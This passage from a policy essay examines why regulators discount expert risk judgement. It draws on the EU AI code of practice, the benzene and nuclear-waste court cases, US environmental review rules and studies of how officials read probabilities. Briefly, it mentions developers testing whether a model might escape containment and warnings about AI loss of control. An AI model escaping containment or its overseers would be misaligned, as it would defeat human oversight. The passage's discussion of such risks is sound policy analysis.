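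The charge of speculation is weaker against the code than against a ban, because a developer can describe how a model might escape, test for it and improve containment without knowing the chance of extinction. The code also allows the developer to express its estimate in words. The charge would be much stronger if the Commission withdrew a model from the market because of a harm that no model has caused, and the Commission would then need the kind of scientific assessment that *Pfizer* requires.

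### Does it leave too much to developers?

Other critics think the EU trusts companies too much. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, other campaign groups and researchers including Stuart Russell objected that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. According to Uuk, they want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results, and to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

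In the example above, the developer chose the scenario, the experts, the limit and the safety margin. It could have consulted only the first two experts and found the risk acceptable. Outside evaluators might not catch this, because they test the model and may have no say in how the developer interprets the results.

Defenders of the code can reply that developers know their models best and that officials would struggle to keep up with detailed rules. The Commission can also check the companies' work. Rules in force since 10 August set out how it can obtain access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. How often it can do this depends on its staff. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that only 40 of the office's 140 employees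 worked on safety before enforcement began.

More staff would help check test results, but they would still have no official limit to compare the risk with. *Pfizer* treats choosing an acceptable level of risk as a political decision for public authorities, separate from the experts' assessment of how large the risk is. The code lets developers do both. The Commission could set the limit itself, for example a maximum yearly chance of an incident that kills more than a thousand people, and leave developers and outside experts to estimate whether a model meets it. The estimates would still be very uncertain, but a company could no longer make its model acceptable by choosing a more generous limit.

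## Why officials discount expert judgement

In the cases so far, officials have often given expert judgement less weight than a measurement, and sometimes no weight at all. This is sometimes reasonable, because a forecast from people with no record of accuracy deserves less weight than a test anyone can repeat. Discounting becomes a bias when an official would have accepted equally weak evidence for a conclusion she liked, or when she treats an uncertain risk as zero. Five common explanations lead to different predictions about who will discount expert judgement and when.

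### Decisions must survive a challenge

An official who expects a lawsuit will want evidence that persuades a judge. If this is the main reason officials discount expert judgement, agencies will discount it most where courts are strictest. But the leading US cases require less certainty than their reputation suggests.

The strictest of them concerned benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The agency had hardly any data on exposures below 10, but its policy was to assume that no amount of a carcinogen is safe and to set the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet.

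The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in July 1980, in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*. Stevens (1980) wrote the leading opinion, though only two other justices joined all of it. He held that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that the old limit left workers with a significant risk. A risk could be significant even if harm was unlikely. Stevens thought a reasonable person might well consider a one in 1,000 chance of death significant, but not one in a billion. OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability or prove the risk with scientific certainty.

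OSHA lost mainly because it never said how large it thought the risk was. An industry witness had estimated that the old limit would cause at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that comes to 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is half the risk Stevens gave as an example of a significant risk. OSHA could have argued that even the industry's figure justified a stricter limit. Instead, it rejected the figure and said the benefits were "likely to be appreciable".

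The test can still fail when experts are very unsure. Suppose they see a 20% chance that a substance kills one exposed worker in 20, and an 80% chance that it is harmless. Each exposed worker's overall risk of death is one in 100, ten times the figure Stevens had in mind. But the substance is probably harmless, so a strict reading of "more likely than not" would leave it unregulated. Stevens reduced this problem by letting OSHA make cautious assumptions about carcinogens if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supports them.

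Three years later, in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (O'Connor 1983), the Court voted 8–0 to uphold a prediction that nobody could test. The NRC had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste would never leak once sealed underground. It admitted that water might get in, and called the evidence that it would find a suitable site "tentative but favorable". O'Connor wrote that judges must generally be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science". It also helped that the NRC had disclosed the uncertainties and had deliberately overestimated other releases by assuming that all the radioactive gas in the fuel would escape before the site closed.

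The two rulings can be reconciled because OSHA had avoided judging the size of the risk, while the NRC had judged it and explained its judgement. The EU's court took a similar approach in *Pfizer*. However, deference protects reassuring predictions, such as the NRC's, as much as alarming ones. An agency that concluded that AI catastrophe was too unlikely to regulate could expect the same treatment if it explained its conclusion equally well.

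US courts have since become more deferential in environmental cases. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that a lower court had given a federal transport board too little deference over a planned railway, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) notes that the ruling extends deference beyond scientific predictions to almost every choice an agency makes in an environmental review, including how much detail to give.

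#### The worst-case rule

Officials have also had to decide how much speculation to require in environmental review. US agencies must publish an assessment before they approve a project with major environmental effects. Under a 1978 rule, an agency that could not obtain important information but went ahead anyway had to describe the worst case and indicate how probable it was. In *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*, Yost (1983) defended the rule as applying only in "rare but important circumstances".

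In 1986, the White House office responsible for the rule dropped the requirement for worst-case analysis, which it thought could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation" (Council on Environmental Quality, 1986). Agencies instead had to disclose what information was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible evidence and assess the effects using generally accepted methods. They still had to consider an unlikely catastrophe if credible scientific evidence supported it and it was not "pure conjecture".

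The 1986 rule was better in principle because it excluded unsupported scenarios rather than improbable ones. The council had earlier proposed a minimum probability but withdrew it after critics objected that it would weaken the analysis of rare disasters. The 1986 rule's weak point was the phrase "generally accepted". Scientists had accepted methods for modelling an oil spill, but an agency assessing a new technology may have no accepted method to use. The council has since concluded that it probably lacks the authority to bind other agencies, and the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) finalized the repeal of all its review rules in January 2026. Agencies now follow their own procedures.

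Fear of a court challenge helps explain why California's SB 53 uses computing power and revenue to decide which companies it covers, since a judge can check both from records. It explains much less about how Washington treated warnings about loss of control in 2026, because nobody could have sued Trump for taking them seriously or asking for a study of them.

Officials are right to demand stronger evidence for a decision that restricts somebody, because that person is entitled to reasons. This doesn't justify demanding it for a decision to commission research or rehearse an emergency. When a restriction rests on expert judgement, officials can provide the reasons by writing down the judgement and the reasoning behind it, as the NRC did in NUREG-1150.

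### Numbers protect weak agencies

Even without a lawsuit, an official may need to convince people who don't trust her. The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials adopt strict numerical rules in large part because powerful outsiders distrust them, and not simply because the rules give better answers. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed its methods of cost-benefit analysis under pressure from Congress, rival agencies and other opponents. French state engineers had more prestige and could rely more on their own judgement.

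Porter's argument suggests that weak agencies will prefer tests and that secure officials will feel freer to use judgement. Critics who doubt a test result can repeat the test, but they can check an expert's judgement only by consulting another expert. A test also protects the official who relies on it, because she can say she followed the procedure.

The UK's AI Security Institute has no power to license models, and ministers promoted it for its measurements. Trump, by contrast, was secure enough to rely openly on his own forecast. But numbers don't always protect the people who produce them. The administration stopped most of CAISI's public reports.

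Test results are also not always easier to check than expert judgement. Critics cannot rerun the NSA's classified benchmark, and they can rerun AISI's tests only if they have the models and the tasks. But they can examine an expert's judgement if the expert has given reasons, a range and answers to calibration questions.

Agencies can also protect themselves from critics by writing very long assessments, though the minister may learn nothing more about the main risk from them. In its 2026 rule, the Council on Environmental Quality quotes the Supreme Court's complaint that "litigation-averse agencies" had been taking more and more time to write increasingly long reviews.

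Officials are justified in preferring numbers to expert judgement when discretion would invite favouritism. If an official could restrict any model she found worrying, a company with friends in government might escape restriction, whereas a published threshold applies to everyone. The preference becomes a bias when the number measures something other than what matters. For example, an official might rely on a model's exact score on hacking exercises because the experts' estimate of the damage spans a factor of 30.

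One remedy is to make judgement as open to inspection as a test, as Cooke's method does where suitable calibration questions exist.

### Experts disagree or have something to gain

Officials often dismiss a warning because the person giving it would benefit from a policy response. This is partly sound, because a warning's strength as evidence depends on how much more likely the expert would be to give it if the danger were real than if it were not.

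Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. An expert with nothing to gain would warn her 80% of the time if it is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. His warning should raise her estimate to about 47%. A second expert, who would profit from new rules, would warn her 90% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it isn't. This expert's warning should raise her estimate only to about 14%.

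The interested expert's warning is therefore much weaker evidence, but it is still evidence. The official would be wrong to lower her estimate below 10% because of his interest, unless he were more likely to warn when the danger was absent than when it was present. By the same reasoning, people who speak against their own interest deserve extra weight, such as an employee who gives up a well-paid job to issue a warning.

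Motives matter much less when the official can check the evidence herself. The best data on low exposures in the benzene case came from Dow Chemical, which had an obvious interest in a lenient limit. Its study found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 would be expected at the general rate. Three or more would occur by chance in only about one in 900 such studies. But the researchers said this did not prove that low exposures were dangerous, because all three men had probably worked with other suspect chemicals and no workers with much higher exposures had died of leukaemia. An official could test both points against employment and medical records, regardless of who paid for the study.

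Disagreement among experts also leads officials to discount them more than they should. If half of a panel puts a risk at 10% and the other half at 0.1%, an official has good reason to distrust any single figure. But if she ignores the panel and acts as if the risk were zero, she is using a lower figure than any expert gave. A simple average would be about 5%, but that could also be badly wrong, so she should check whether her decision would change between 0.1% and 10%.

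This explanation fits the warnings of 2026, since David Sacks called one of them part of a coordinated media operation. It does not explain Britain's failure to prepare for COVID-19, because the experts advising ministers disagreed too little.

Governments have tried two remedies. The EU bars people who work for AI developers from its scientific panel. This addresses financial interests but not strong prior opinions. The other remedy is to report dissent instead of trying to remove it. In 1986 the Council on Environmental Quality required agencies to summarise credible evidence about serious effects, including responsible opposing views based on accepted methods. Reporting dissent is probably better for AI, because so many of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them.

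### Costs now, benefits later

An official can believe a warning and still do nothing about it. Suppose a minister expects to stay in office for three years and faces a catastrophe with a 1% chance each year. It has about a 10% chance of happening within ten years, but only about a 3% chance of happening while she is in office. She would suffer all the political damage from an expensive precaution. If it worked, nothing would happen, and her opponents could say she had wasted the money.

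Research on disasters suggests that voters make this problem worse. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that US voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

In the benzene case, too, the costs were more visible than the benefits. OSHA expected employers to need about $266 million of new equipment to meet its limit of 1 part per million, but gave no figure for the deaths the limit would prevent. After losing in court, OSHA did not set that limit again until *Benzene* (1987), and by then researchers had better data. *Benzene and leukemia. An epidemiologic risk assessment* (1987) estimated past exposure for each member of a group of exposed workers whose rate of death from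 leukaemia was about 3.4 times the expected rate.

A later analysis, *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, estimates that exposures above 1 part per million between 1978 and 1987 will eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths from leukaemia. The range is wide, and the industry witness's figures imply only about three cancer deaths from nine years of delay. But if the analysis is even roughly right, waiting for better proof caused deaths. Nobody can identify the workers the earlier limit would have saved, so no official had to explain the delay to their families.

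In *Warning about War* (2020), a study of warnings in foreign policy, Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto argue that whether leaders heed a warning depends on more than their will to act. It also depends on the type of conflict, the political situation and the relationship between the person giving the warning and the person receiving it. After a war, it is easy to blame a lack of will, because the accurate warning stands out, but at the time it was one of many competing reports. On this view, an AI scientist whom a minister already knows and trusts may be more persuasive than a petition signed by a thousand strangers.

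This explanation fits Trump's decisions in 2026 fairly well, since he accepted voluntary promises and refused a slowdown. It does not fit the EU's ban on virginiamycin, which immediately cost farmers and Pfizer money to prevent a harm that might have taken years to appear.

Waiting is justified if better evidence will arrive soon and officials can still act on it. A benefit that comes later is also worth somewhat less, but at a discount rate of 3% a year it keeps about three-quarters of its value after ten years. Discounting therefore cannot justify ignoring a catastrophe that might happen within a decade. Officials show bias when they give a benefit less weight because a successor will get the credit.

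Cheap interim measures can reduce the conflict. OSHA's 1978 benzene rule required employers to monitor the air and offer medical examinations above 0.5 parts per million, half the new limit. Justice Stevens pointed out that monitoring below a limit lets an agency keep checking its assumptions and tighten the limit if they prove wrong. Incident reporting could do the same for AI if it includes near misses. The statutory body that Britain's COVID-19 inquiry recommended would be a stronger remedy because it would outlast any minister.

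### How officials read probabilities

An official may also misunderstand what the experts mean. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a plan to land exiles in Cuba and privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy in a report that it had "a fair chance of success". Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount that the report's author meant "not too good", while Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. The landing, at the Bay of Pigs, failed.

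Despite such cases, many intelligence agencies have preferred words to numbers. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. Defenders of this practice usually argue that a figure such as 30% makes a guess look scientific, so a leader might take risks too readily or stop looking for more information.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this defence in preregistered survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. They compared how people responded to probabilities in numbers and in words. Contrary to the usual defence, people who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information.

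When people had to make the estimates themselves, however, they expressed more unjustified certainty with numbers than with words, and the least accurate estimators were the most affected. This suggests that experts should give officials numbers, but need training first. It is less clear how the result applies to AI, because officials may disagree about whether releasing or restricting a powerful model is the risky action.

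A much larger study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), shows how inaccurate officials' own intuitions are. It analyses 63,130 estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chance that statements about international affairs were true. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

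Statements that officials gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of error, is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. Someone who says 90% and is right 57% of the time scores 0.354 on average (0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9²). Saying 50% every time would score 0.25, and choosing numbers at random would score about 0.335.

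These officials were more likely to believe a false statement than to reject a true one. This counts against the idea that officials are naturally too sceptical of warnings, since the same tendency could make them exaggerate a threat. But they were answering surveys quickly, and they may judge more carefully at work. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the analysts were underconfident.

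Policymakers may also respond to evidence selectively. In experiments reported in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville showed policymakers, practitioners and researchers results from evaluations of development programmes. Participants changed their minds more in response to good news than to bad, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. If officials treat AI risk in the same way, a reassuring test will influence them more than an alarming one of equal quality, and a wide range around an estimate will barely affect them. The experiments concerned programmes that people hoped would work, so it is only plausible that the findings extend to AI risk.

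Misreading may explain why officials discount expert judgement about AI, since the International AI Safety Report gives experts' views on loss of control in words rather than numbers. It does not explain the NRC's decision in 1979 to stop relying on its overall estimate of reactor risk. The NRC was justified in discounting that estimate because reviewers had found specific faults in it, whereas an official who ignores a well-documented 5% because it "sounds unlikely" has no such reason.

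Some evidence supports two inexpensive remedies. Two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence in the NATO study. The second remedy, for agencies that insist on words rather than numbers, is to base word lists on data about how people interpret each term. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built such lists in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, and readers understood them better than the lists used by the UN's climate panel and by US and British intelligence. Britain's risk register goes further by attaching a percentage range to every likelihood score.
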